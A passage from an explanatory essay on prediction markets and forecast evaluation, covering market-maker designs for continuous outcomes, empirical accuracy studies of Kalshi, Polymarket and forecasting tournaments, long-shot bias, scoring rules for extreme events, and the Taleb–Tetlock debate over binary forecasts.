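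The theorem matters less when a quantity has a known maximum and officials report it to a fixed number of decimal places, because the number of possible outcomes is then finite. Rounding doesn't help if there is no maximum. Opening prices must add up to 1, so in a market on a death toll, the prices of ever larger tolls must approach zero, and the LMSR operator's loss on those outcomes grows without limit. The expected loss can still be modest. If the opening prices of 0, 1, 2 and 3 deaths are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, and keep halving, the expected loss is $139 when *b* is $100 and the prices match the true probabilities.

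### Which condition to give up

**Fixed bins.** An operator can divide the range into intervals in advance and run an ordinary LMSR on them. Doubling the number of bins adds only $69 to the maximum loss when *b* is $100. *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities* (Dudík, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a market at Carnegie Mellon University that used 365 bins, one for each day of a year, to forecast when a new computer science building would open. With *b* at $100, its maximum loss would have been $590. The operator must choose the bins before anyone knows where precision will matter. Traders cannot bet on anything narrower than a bin, and Hanson notes that adding dividing points later can raise the operator's expected cost.

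**Smaller subsidies for finer detail.** Dudík and colleagues run several LMSRs at once and use software to keep their prices consistent. The first market splits the range into halves, the second into quarters, the third into eighths, and so on. The *k*th market has 2ᵏ intervals and its own subsidy parameter *b*ₖ, so its maximum loss is *k* *b*ₖ ln 2. If *b*ₖ shrinks fast enough, the sum of these losses is finite. With *b*ₖ at $50, $25, $12.50 and so on, the total stays below $139 however many markets are added.

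This design drops the condition that shares in a tiny interval cost almost nothing. If the operator can lose at most $139, 1,000 shares in an interval that contains the outcome must cost at least $861, however narrow the interval is. Small purchases therefore move the prices of very narrow intervals sharply, so those prices are weak evidence of what most traders believe. This is reasonable if the buyer of the forecast cares mainly about the broad shape of the distribution.

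**Splitting bins as orders arrive.** The operator can instead start with one bin and split bins whenever an order has new endpoints. Gao and Chen analyse a version that divides the old bin's probability equally among its pieces. Each order can cut one bin into at most three, so it adds at most *b* ln 3 to the maximum loss, or about $110 when *b* is $100. The loss is finite for any given number of orders, but a thousand orders could cost the operator about $110,000.

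Equal splitting also encourages bets that don't reflect traders' beliefs. If the first order is for 40 to 41 on a scale of 0 to 100, the intervals 0 to 40, 40 to 41 and 41 to 100 all start at 33 cents. Gao and Chen observe that a trader could buy the widest interval. Splitting the probability in proportion to width removes this incentive but makes the operator's loss unlimited again.

**Variable payouts.** In a dynamic parimutuel market, holders of winning shares split the pool instead of receiving $1 per share. The operator can lose no more than it put in at the start. With a finite number of outcomes, a trader who backs the right one never loses money, but Gao and colleagues show that she can lose money when the market is on a continuous quantity.

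For example, suppose the operator puts in $100, which buys one share across the whole range under the market's cost formula. A trader pays $58 for one share of the lower half. A second trader then pays $28 for eight shares of a narrow interval inside the lower half, covering one hundredth of the range, and the outcome falls there. Ten shares now divide a pool of $186, so the first trader gets $18.60 back. She loses about $39 even though her prediction was correct, because the second trader's more precise bet holds eight of the ten winning shares. A trader in such a market has to predict later bets as well as the outcome, which makes the prices harder to interpret as probabilities.

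The operator can limit its loss by letting the price of an interval reach $1 after a finite number of purchases. Nobody can profit from buying more, so the loss stops growing. A market based on the Brier score works this way. With *b* at $100 and equal opening prices, the price of any bin reaches $1 once someone has bought 200 shares of it, and the operator never loses more than $100 however many bins there are. Gao and Chen consider such designs possible but less interesting, because a trader who agrees with a price of $1 has no way to add her support, although one who disagrees can sell.

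An operator can also sell fewer kinds of bet. In *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan design markets that offer a relatively small set of contracts with bounded payoffs, even when the number of possible outcomes is infinite. Hanson describes a contract of this kind that pays nothing if a quantity is below a lower limit, $1 if it is above an upper limit, and a proportional amount in between. Its price gives an average forecast within those limits, but traders cannot use it to bet on whether the outcome will be at the upper limit or ten times as large.

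### Exchanges that match traders

An exchange that only matches buyers with sellers needs no subsidy, and its operator risks nothing on the outcome if every trader deposits enough to cover her largest possible loss.

Gao and colleagues show how such an exchange could handle bets on arbitrary intervals. It collects orders and accepts a combination only if the money received covers the payout for every possible outcome. Suppose one person offers 60 cents for a share of "below 50" and another offers 50 cents for a share of "50 or above". The exchange would collect $1.10 and owe $1 whatever happens, so it can accept both. If the second person instead offers 30 cents for "above 70", the exchange would collect 90 cents but owe $1 for any outcome below 50 or above 70, so it must reject both. A computer can find the best combination quickly even with many orders, but the more freedom people have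 to choose intervals, the less likely their orders are to form a combination the exchange can accept.

A lack of matches can also reduce trading further. Chen and Pennock point out that posting an order in a quiet market reveals the trader's information but offers little chance of a trade. Traders therefore stay away. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) reports that prediction markets run like stock exchanges often have low liquidity.

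Professional market makers can quote prices with their own money when there are too few other traders, but Moallemi and colleagues note that this is impractical for many obscure or short-lived questions. A question that only a few specialists understand may therefore get no trades on an exchange. The LMSR can extract information from a single trader if someone is willing to pay for it.

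## How accurate market prices are, and why prices near zero mislead

Hanson designed the LMSR for questions that attract too few traders to sustain an ordinary exchange. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested it against an exchange in a randomised experiment. The data came from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In the third season, the organisers randomly assigned 664 people to an exchange that matched buyers with sellers and 679 to an LMSR, and later expanded both groups to 750 people. Everyone could trade on the same 147 questions with $10,000 of play money.

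The LMSR's prices had an average Brier penalty of 0.211, which is 14% lower than the exchange's 0.245, on a scale where 2 is the worst score. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40. The gap is still small compared with the variation between questions, at roughly an eighth of a standard deviation.

On the fitted trend, the LMSR's lead shrank from 0.043 when a question opened to 0.009 just before it resolved. The exchange did worst on questions with fewer than about 100 traders, as expected from Hanson's argument. But the correlation with the number of traders was only 0.17, and traders chose their own questions, so the less popular ones may have differed in other ways.

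### Markets and scored surveys

The same tournament compared markets with surveys. In the surveys, each person stated a probability and received a Brier score. An algorithm averaged the answers, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the average away from 50%. In a 2017 paper, Atanasov and his colleagues reported that surveys of teams beat the market. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* describes the winning method as teams of up to 15 people combined with the algorithm.

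The later study compared team surveys with an LMSR on 136 questions, and most of the surveys' lead disappeared. It tested both methods on ordinary forecasters and on people who had finished in the top 2% of an earlier season. The table shows the average Brier penalties.

| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Top forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| LMSR market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team survey | 0.203 | 0.156 |

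Using top forecasters lowered the penalty by about 0.045, although there were only a third as many of them. Using a survey instead of a market lowered it by about 0.015, which could easily be chance. Part of that smaller difference came from the algorithm, which pushed the survey averages away from 50%. When Atanasov and colleagues adjusted the top traders' prices just as strongly, the market's penalty fell from 0.173 to 0.161. The adjustment turns a price of 80% into 86% and a price of 4% into 1.5%.

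Forecasters' ranks were more consistent from one season to the next in the surveys (a correlation of 0.38) than in the markets (0.20). Atanasov and colleagues had expected this because the Brier penalty on any question is bounded, whereas a single large bet can determine a trader's earnings for the season. But the best traders did as well as the best survey forecasters when both groups later made forecasts in the same surveys.

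All these markets used play money and had hundreds of traders. Scientific American noted after the 2017 result that nobody knew whether real money and thousands of traders would have helped.

### A million resolved questions

Kalshi and Polymarket now have many more traders, who bet real money. In October 2026, Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and three colleagues published a study in *PNAS* of 1,014,122 forecasts from those two exchanges, the play-money market Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecasts spanned ten years, twelve subjects and periods from hours to years. Events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time across platforms, according to the abstract quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok 2026).

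*Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) describes a study in which forecasts were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. They improved after that mainly because traders became better at telling which events would happen. The study also found that the platforms consistently overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of election-related events.

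Security events priced at 75% happened only about 63% of the time, according to *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, for which the Israeli newspaper Globes interviewed Gilead about the study. He said traders were more accurate about war than about peace because of wishful thinking. He also said that 80% of the questions concerned sport and economics. Good calibration over the whole set is therefore weak evidence that prices are accurate for conflict or technology, where the study found errors.

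DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports a less favorable study of about 2,500 markets by Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang, which found that Polymarket was the least accurate platform and Kalshi the second least.

### Calibration and information

Decker's objection to judging markets by calibration alone was a response to the *PNAS* study. He recommends splitting the Brier penalty into parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability, and let *p*ₖ be the probability in group *k*, *o*ₖ the share of its events that happened, and *ō* the share that happened overall. Then

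penalty = average of (*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − average of (*o*ₖ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*),

with each group weighted by its number of forecasts. The first term is calibration error. The second, often called discrimination, measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. The third depends only on the questions. In the earlier example of a town where it rains on 30% of days, the third term is 0.21 for everyone. The forecaster who always said 30% had no discrimination, and the one who said 90% or 10% had 0.12, which gave her a penalty of 0.09.

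A calibration check alone would not have revealed the top forecasters' advantage in the tournament. Calibration error was 0.009 in their surveys and 0.008 in the ordinary forecasters' surveys. Their whole advantage came from better discrimination, which was 0.44 compared with 0.37.

A more useful test of a market is whether it beats the best forecast available elsewhere. Kalshi passes this test for the next day's high temperature. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, studied five years of contracts on seven American cities. After one hour of trading, the market's typical error was about 10% smaller than that of the National Blend of Models, the most accurate single public forecast. The market was more accurate in six of the seven cities. Traders were not just copying the public forecast, because between its updates it moved four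 times as far towards the market as the market moved towards it.

Kalshi's record in forecasting the economy is mixed. Klement's *Can prediction markets predict?* describes a 2026 Federal Reserve study by Diercks, Katz and Wright. In the six months before an interest-rate decision, Kalshi's forecasts were significantly better than those implied by federal funds futures and about as good as a survey of professional forecasters. Kalshi beat the Bloomberg consensus of economists on headline inflation but lost to it on unemployment and on core inflation, which excludes food and energy. The data start in 2022, so each comparison rests on a few dozen monthly releases. Kalshi has the advantage of updating every day, while the professional survey appears once a quarter.

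In Decker's own comparisons, the markets also consistently beat every alternative he tried except sports betting odds, which are market prices themselves. He then tested whether extra money improves accuracy. Bigger markets were not systematically more accurate, but that could be because people bet most on questions that are hard to forecast. So he followed traders on Polymarket who had just won a bet. They tend to put their winnings into the kinds of market they already use, so an election result can send money into New York weather contracts for reasons unrelated to the weather. These windfalls did not change prices or accuracy in the short run.

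This doesn't contradict the tournament result. The exchange there did worse when traders could find nobody to trade with, and adding cash to a market that already works doesn't test for that problem. Decker also thinks people may invest in better forecasts when they expect a large market, an effect that a test of sudden windfalls cannot detect.

### Overpriced long shots

Average accuracy matters little to someone watching for a disaster, because nearly all the prices they watch are low. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* counted 2,821 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on risks such as military strikes, measles outbreaks and bank failures.

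Low-priced contracts on Kalshi have won less often than their prices implied. Jon Becker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets* analysed 72.1 million trades from 2021 to 2025. Contracts trading at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time, so their buyers lost about 16% of what they paid on average.

*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found a much bigger loss of over 60% after fees for people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents. The study used 46,282 contracts up to April 2025 and recorded each one's price at most once a day over the ten days before it closed. Becker counted trades, so the busiest markets dominate his figures. Kalshi's volume rose sharply when it added sport in January 2025, so Becker's trades probably come mostly from the later period, and Bürgi and colleagues saw some evidence that the bias was shrinking. Both studies found an error in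 the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

People also seem to overpay for "yes". In Becker's data, buying "yes" at 1 cent lost 41% on average, while buying "no" at 1 cent gained 23%. Both are long shots, so both would have lost money if people simply overpaid for long shots. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found the same preference in 41.6 million Kalshi trades, with traders betting too heavily on "yes" in markets that mostly settled "no". *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that Manifold's prices also overstated "yes", by about 8 percentage points early on and by 1 point near resolution.

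The bounded payout helps explain why sellers don't correct overpricing near zero. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and is worth 2. The buyer loses 60% of her stake on average. The seller has to put up 95 cents to make an average of 3 cents, a return of 3.2%, and she loses all 95 cents if the event happens.

### Money tied up until resolution

A return of 3.2% may be attractive over a week but not over a year. A trader who sells a one-year contract at 4 cents ties up 96 cents to earn at most 4. If she could instead earn 4% risk-free interest, the 96 cents would grow to 99.84 cents. Selling the contract therefore earns her at most 0.16 cents more than the interest would, even if the event is impossible.

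More generally, let *P* be the price of "yes" in dollars, *q* the probability a trader assigns to "yes", and *r* the interest rate until resolution. Selling "yes" at *P* is equivalent to buying "no" for 1 − *P*, which she expects to return 1 − *q* on average. If she is risk-neutral, she sells only if 1 − *q* exceeds (1 − *P*)(1 + *r*), and buys "yes" only if *q* exceeds *P*(1 + *r*).

At a price of 4 cents and an interest rate of 4%, a trader sells if she thinks the chance is below 0.16% and buys if she thinks it is above 4.16%. Anyone whose estimate falls between those figures has no reason to trade. A few enthusiasts could therefore hold the price at 4 cents even if most people in the market put the chance at 0.5%.

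The table shows the lowest price at which someone would sell if she is certain the event will not happen and can earn 4% a year elsewhere.

| Time to resolution | Lowest price she would accept |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.1 cents |
| 1 month | 0.3 cents |
| 6 months | 1.9 cents |
| 1 year | 3.8 cents |
| 3 years | 11.1 cents |
| 5 years | 17.8 cents |

There is some evidence that discounting affects prices. Bürgi and colleagues cite Page and Clemen's finding that on Intrade, an earlier prediction market, long shots were overpriced and favourites underpriced well before the closing date but not shortly before it. Discounting would produce that pattern, because a buyer of a 96-cent favourite ties up 96 cents to earn 4. It cannot explain the losses on Kalshi in the last ten days before closing, when the interest on a contract is about a tenth of a cent.

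Interest doesn't explain every low price far from resolution either. Globes mentions a 4-cent Polymarket contract on whether the United States would admit by the end of 2026 that aliens exist. With about two months left, interest accounted for less than 1 cent of the price. Someone sure that the answer was no could have earned over 4% in those two months by selling. Either traders saw a real chance of such an announcement, or too few of them thought the profit was worth the trouble and the risk.

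An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money that traders have tied up. The minimum price then depends on the difference between that rate and the return available elsewhere. If the exchange pays 3% and a bank pays 4%, the one-year minimum falls from 3.8 cents to about 1 cent. If the exchange also pays 4%, the minimum disappears for traders who would otherwise keep their money in the bank. Hanania's *Prediction Markets Need Prestige Signals to Fulfill Their Mission* quotes an essay in which Whitaker and Mazlish observe that money in a prediction market also can't be invested in shares. A trader who expects 7% from shares and receives 4% from the exchange gives up 3% a year, so she would want nearly 3 cents to sell a one-year contract on an impossible event.

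### Fees, price steps and insurance

Fees raise the minimum further. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged the person who accepted an offer $0.07 × *P* × (1 − *P*) per contract and charged nothing to the person who posted it. At 4 cents, the fee is 0.27 cents, or about 7% of the most a seller can make. Kalshi also rounded the total fee up to the next cent, so someone who accepted an offer and sold a single contract at 4 cents paid a quarter of her maximum profit in fees.

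Prices on Kalshi moved in whole cents, from 1 to 99. In the one-year example, someone certain that the event will not happen needs at least 4.1 cents to cover interest and the fee, so whole-cent pricing raises her minimum to 5 cents. The 1-cent minimum also hides differences between very small risks. The lowest price at which anyone can buy "yes" is 1 cent, whether the event has one chance in 1,000 or one in a million.

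Bergring, in a thesis at Aalto University, attributes the long-shot bias to price steps and fees rather than errors of judgement. Price steps and fees probably account for some of the bias, but they should affect "yes" and "no" contracts alike. They therefore don't explain why, in Becker's data, one gained money at 1 cent and the other lost money.

A price can also be too high because buyers want insurance. *Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets* gives the example of a driver who pays more for car insurance than her expected loss because a crash would hurt her in other ways. Competition between insurers keeps the extra charge small because they can spread the risk of car crashes over many drivers, which they can't do with a disaster that hurts everyone at once.

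Chen and Pennock's formula for a risk-averse trader's price shows how large the effect might be. Suppose everyone puts the chance of a banking collapse at 1%, and an extra dollar would be worth three times as much after a collapse as otherwise. The price would be 0.03/(0.03 + 0.99), or 2.9 cents. The effect reverses if people doubt that the exchange would survive to pay them.

### Which low prices to trust

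A low price is most reliable when resolution is days away, trading is active and many similar questions have already resolved. Daily temperature contracts meet all these conditions. Some correction is still sensible, and Becker's averages suggest a probability of about 4% for a 5-cent price and about 0.6% for a 1-cent "yes" price.

When resolution is a year or more away, a low price is mainly evidence that the probability is not high. If a contract costs 4 cents, people who think the chance is well above 4% have a reason to buy and push the price up, but people who think it is 0.5% have no reason to sell. The price is therefore better evidence that the chance is not 15% than that it is 4% rather than 0.4%.

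A contract on a hantavirus pandemic falls between these cases. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reports that, soon after an outbreak on a cruise ship in May, Polymarket gave a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic during the year. The price later fell to 5%, with about $14 million in shares traded. If half a year remained and traders could earn 4% elsewhere, only those who put the chance below about 3.1% would have had a reason to sell at 5%. The fall from 19% is informative because interest can explain very little of it, but the 5% price could easily be a couple of points too high.

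Inside information can make a low price far too low. *Prediction Market Odds* (Frances, 2026) reports an analysis by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective of more than 400,000 settled Polymarket markets. Of the bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced below 35%, 14% paid out across the platform, but 52% paid out in markets on military and defence events. This can be consistent with the *PNAS* study's finding that platforms overestimate the probability of conflict events on average. Most low prices on military action may be too high, while those that attract a sudden large bet are too low because the buyer has inside information. In these markets, a large purchase at a low price is a warning that the price may be too low, even if it has barely moved.

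Traders can also move a price without having any new information. Globes reported about $49 million in trading on Polymarket's contract on the next Israeli prime minister, but Gilead said a few thousand dollars could still influence its prices. He advised people to ignore the market in the last days of the campaign, when Israel bans new polls and there is nothing to check the price against. A low price on a rare disaster is often hard to check for the same reason, because there may be no other current forecast.

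## Extreme outcomes and yes-or-no contracts

A contract on a dam failure pays the same amount whether the flood destroys one barn or a whole city. Even a perfectly accurate price would not indicate how bad the failure is likely to be. Forecasters can supply that information by giving probabilities for different amounts of harm, such as numbers of deaths or dollars of damage, but a single extreme outcome can dominate the scores of those forecasts.

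### Scoring a forecast of an amount

For a forecast of an amount, the log score becomes the log density score, −ln *f*(*y*), where *f*(*y*) is the forecast's density (its probability per unit) at the actual outcome *y*.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier penalties at every threshold, uses cumulative probabilities instead. Let *F*(*x*) be the forecast probability that the outcome is *x* or less. Then

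CRPS = ∫ *F*(*x*)² d*x* over all *x* below *y*, plus ∫ (1 − *F*(*x*))² d*x* over all *x* above *y*.

Suppose a forecaster issues a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the outcome is *y*, her log loss is 0.92 + *y*²/2, which grows with the square of *y*, while her CRPS is about *y* − 0.56 for large *y* and so grows linearly. The table compares her with a forecaster who uses the same centre but twice the standard deviation.

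| Outcome | Log loss, narrow curve | Log loss, wide curve | CRPS, narrow curve | CRPS, wide curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 14.1 | 9.4 | 8.9 |

If the narrow curve is correct in ordinary rounds, the wide forecaster does worse by an average of 0.32 per round under the log score and 0.09 under the CRPS. A single outcome of 10 then makes up for about 116 ordinary rounds under the log score, but only about six under the CRPS.

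The log score rewards forecasters for leaving some probability near the extreme outcome, while the CRPS mainly rewards them for being close to it. If the outcome were 10, a third forecaster who had centred a narrow curve on 2 would have a CRPS of 7.4, better than the wide forecaster's. But her log loss would be 32.9, more than twice the wide forecaster's.

Machete suggests choosing a scoring rule based on which error would do more harm. For a British drought he prefers the log score, because water companies might let people use too much water if forecasters underestimate the risk. For extreme inflation he prefers the spherical score, because an exaggerated forecast could set off panic buying. The CRPS gives the same expected penalty to two forecasts whose errors are equal and opposite.

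### Judging forecasters only on disasters

People often judge forecasters by whether they saw a disaster coming and ignore their forecasts for the times when nothing happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this favours people who always predict a calamity. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015.

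They simulated 10,000 rounds in which the outcome was a signal plus a larger amount of random noise. The ideal forecaster saw the signal and issued the correct distribution. Another forecaster ignored the signal and always gave the long-run distribution. An "extremist" always added 2.5 to the ideal forecast, a shift of 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. The table shows each forecaster's average CRPS.

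| Forecaster | All rounds | Only rounds with the highest 5% of outcomes | All rounds, counting only thresholds above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Ignores the signal | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme rounds. The log score gives the same reversal.

The reversal happens because selecting rounds by their outcome makes a proper rule improper. If a judge multiplies a proper score by a weight *w*(*y*) that depends on the outcome, a forecaster who believes the density is *g*(*y*) does best by reporting a density proportional to *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*). When only disasters count, she should describe what a disaster would look like and ignore the chance that none occurs. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who is penalized only if the event happens should always report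 100%.

The same thing happened with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model with the best overall scores did worse than a simpler one when they scored only the quarters with the lowest growth or highest inflation. In the high-inflation quarters, all four models appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter.

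A judge who cares about extremes can weight the thresholds instead of the outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ *w*(*x*) (*F*(*x*) − *I*(*x*))² d*x*,

where *I*(*x*) is 1 if the outcome was *x* or less and 0 otherwise. In the last column of the table, the weight is 1 for thresholds above 1.64 and 0 for the rest. Every round still counts, so the extremist pays for each false alarm. In weather forecasting, *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) uses this score to test a machine-learning system on extreme weather. The system gets no penalty when the forecast and the weather both stay below the threshold, and it gets one for missing an extreme as well as for a false alarm.

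Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later provided one.

### The limits of scoring tails

Weighting the thresholds removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it cannot make up for having too few extreme events to score. If no outcome crosses the threshold, the forecaster who gave the extreme region the least probability gets the best weighted score. Suppose a river has a 1% chance each year of flooding above a certain level, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. There is an 82% chance of no such flood in 20 years, in which case the second forecaster will have the better score every year.

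Lerch and colleagues saw this effect in a simulation with 100 outcomes from a fat-tailed distribution, one whose rare extreme values strongly affect its average. As they raised the threshold, tests based on the weighted CRPS increasingly favored the incorrect forecast, which had a thinner tail. Weighted scores did not consistently detect the better forecast more often than ordinary scores. A theorem by Neyman and Pearson partly explains why. When one of two fully specified distributions is true, the most powerful test compares their total log scores over all the data, so ignoring ordinary outcomes discards evidence.

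Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved more fundamental limits on scoring functions. Their results cover the tail exponent, which determines how quickly probabilities shrink as outcomes get larger. If the exponent is *a*, the chance of exceeding a very large value *x* is roughly proportional to 1/*x*^*a*, so a lower exponent means a fatter tail.

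They first show that no scoring function can always make the true tail exponent a forecaster's best report. Such a function would have to make 3 the best report for a distribution with an exponent of 3, and 1.5 the best report for one with an exponent of 1.5. Any mixture of the two has an exponent of 1.5, even if it is 99.9999% the thinner-tailed distribution, because the fatter tail eventually dominates. A forecaster who believes in a mixture should therefore always expect a higher score from reporting 1.5 than from reporting 3. But her expected score for each report is a weighted average of its expected scores under the two distributions, so the advantage shifts smoothly from 3 to 1.5 as the fatter-tailed distribution's share grows. At some mixture the two reports must tie, and she has no reason to prefer the true exponent.

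Asking for the whole distribution doesn't solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that under any proper scoring rule, a forecast with a much fatter tail than the true distribution can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. For example, suppose a forecaster judged by the log score mixes a one-in-a-million share of a very fat-tailed distribution into the correct forecast. This lowers the density by at most one part in a million, so her loss rises by at most about 0.000001, even though her forecast now has an entirely different tail.

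The CRPS is also insensitive to a tail that is too thin. The expected excess penalty is ∫ (*F*(*x*) − *P*(*x*))² d*x*, where *P* is the true cumulative probability. Suppose there is a 1% chance that damage will exceed $100 million, with a tail exponent of 1.5 beyond that point. A forecaster gets everything right up to $100 million but assumes that damage cannot go any higher. She underestimates the expected damage by $2 million, but her expected CRPS is only $5,000 worse than the best possible because the score squares probabilities that are already tiny. Under a log score, her penalty would be infinite if damage passed $100 million, but there is a 99% chance that it would not.

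Some questions about extremes are easier to score. A sponsor can pay for an honest report of a high quantile, such as the level of damage that has a 1% chance of being exceeded, and can ask for the average loss beyond that level along with it. Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that people usually want these figures anyway and use the exponent only to get them. But an incentive to be honest doesn't make a forecaster accurate. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) explains that a forecast can pass the standard calibration checks and still be unreliable for extremes, even if it comes from a model trained on a weighted score.

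### Taleb's case against yes-or-no forecasts

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, argues that yes-or-no forecasts are the wrong tool for most serious harms. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) gives the fullest version of the argument.

He starts from the premise that many harms, such as war deaths, earthquake damage and medical bills, have no known maximum, or have one too remote to matter in practice. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, examined major pandemics over about 2,500 years and found that the death tolls were extremely fat-tailed.

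A binary contract pays according to whether a threshold was crossed. Taleb compares this to health insurance that pays a fixed sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness or its severity. The fixed payment matters for fat-tailed harms because they vary so widely in size.

Suppose that above some level the chance of exceeding *x* is *C*/*x*^*a*, where *C* is a constant and *a* is greater than 1. Consider only the outcomes above a high threshold *K*. Each is at least *K*, and the chance that one of them also exceeds a larger value *x* is (*K*/*x*)^*a*. Adding up these chances gives the average amount by which the outcomes exceed *K*:

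∫ (*K*/*x*)^*a* d*x* from *K* to infinity = *K*/(*a* − 1).

The average outcome beyond the threshold is therefore *K* + *K*/(*a* − 1), or *K* × *a*/(*a* − 1).

| Tail exponent *a* | Average as a multiple of the threshold | Average loss among those above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | $1.5 billion |
| 2 | 2 | $2 billion |
| 1.15 | 7.7 | $7.7 billion |

The multiple is the same at every high threshold, so losses above $10 billion would average $77 billion if the exponent were 1.15. For a normal distribution, the multiple shrinks towards 1 as the threshold rises. It is 1.15 at a threshold that one outcome in 100 exceeds, and 1.06 at one in 10,000. So if a normally distributed quantity has crossed a high threshold, we know roughly how large it is. With a fat tail there is no typical size, and Taleb concludes that a word like "collapse" doesn't describe a definite event.

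He also shows that the probability of crossing a threshold and the expected harm can move in opposite directions. Suppose the expected damage is $100 million and damage follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve often used for amounts that cannot be negative. If the standard deviation of the logarithm of damage rises from 0.5 to 2 while the expected damage stays the same, the chance of exceeding $100 million falls from 40% to 16%, so a binary contract at that threshold would lose more than half its value. But the part of the expected damage that comes from outcomes above $100 million rises from $60 million to $84 million.

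Small changes in a probability can also hide much larger changes in expected harm. In *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, Taleb considers a harm with a 2% chance of crossing a threshold and a tail exponent of about 1.23. He then lowers the exponent until the chance reaches 4%, which doubles the value of the binary contract but multiplies the expected harm from outcomes above the threshold by about 37. This is close to the worst case, because the new exponent is about 1.01 and the average becomes infinite at 1. If the exponent had started at 3, the same doubling would have multiplied the expected harm by only 2.2.

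### Morgan Stanley's hedge

Taleb's main real-world example is the investment bank Morgan Stanley. In 2007, before American house prices fell sharply, the bank expected trouble in the property market and took a position to profit from it. The position gained from a modest fall but lost money in a severe one. The fall was severe, and by Taleb's figure the bank lost $10 billion even though it had predicted the crisis.

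The example shows that someone can forecast a yes-or-no question correctly and still make a ruinous decision. It illustrates binary contracts less exactly, although Taleb's working paper describes the position as a binary hedge, because the buyer of a binary contract can lose only what she paid for it. Her risk is being underinsured. Suppose a bank loses $10 million for every percentage point that house prices fall, and buys contracts that pay $100 million if prices fall by at least 10%. The payout exactly covers the loss from a 10% fall. If prices fall 30%, the bank loses $300 million but still receives only $100 million.

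In another of Taleb's examples, a fund can correctly forecast an average and still lose money. The fund earns 1 − *x*² each day, where *x* is the size of that day's price move, and it predicts that the average move will be below 1. In one week, prices move by 1 on five days and don't move on the other two, and the fund gains 2. In another week, prices don't move for six days and then move by 5, and the fund loses 18. The average move is 0.71 in both weeks, so the prediction is right both times.

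Taleb accepts yes-or-no forecasts where the stakes are also yes-or-no, as in elections, sports bets and a single patient's survival. Many decisions about open-ended harms are yes-or-no too. A town below a dam has to decide whether to evacuate, and if any failure would flood it, the town mainly needs to know the probability of failure. An insurer deciding how much money to hold in reserve also needs to know the size of the losses.

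### Tetlock's reply

In the IARPA forecasting tournament, psychologist Philip Tetlock led a research team that identified and trained unusually accurate forecasters, whom it called superforecasters. Taleb and Tetlock (2013) warned in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* that using binary bets to hedge open-ended risks "can be disastrous". They later disagreed about what followed from this warning.

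The dispute became public during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) used the pandemic to argue against relying on single forecasts of fat-tailed quantities. They also called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" that tried to assess extreme risks with sports-like tournaments. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) responded with three main arguments in *False Dichotomy Alert*.

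Tetlock and colleagues said that the programme had never tried to measure extreme risks. Its purpose was to help intelligence analysts with questions that would resolve soon, so that forecasters could learn from rapid feedback. The organisers chose questions about events to which experts gave a chance of between 10% and 90%. On more than 400 of these questions, the team's average Brier penalties were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market for analysts with access to classified information. Tetlock and colleagues compared Taleb's criticism to dismissing a method that improves eyesight by 30% because people still can't see a predator miles away. They added that better forecasts of small naval clashes might give early warning of a large war.

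Their next argument drew on signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well a person can tell real threats from harmless ones and how readily they raise an alarm. Anyone can catch more real threats by raising more alarms, but they will also raise more false ones. A more skilled person raises fewer false alarms while catching the same number of real threats. They illustrated this with approximate skill levels from the tournament.

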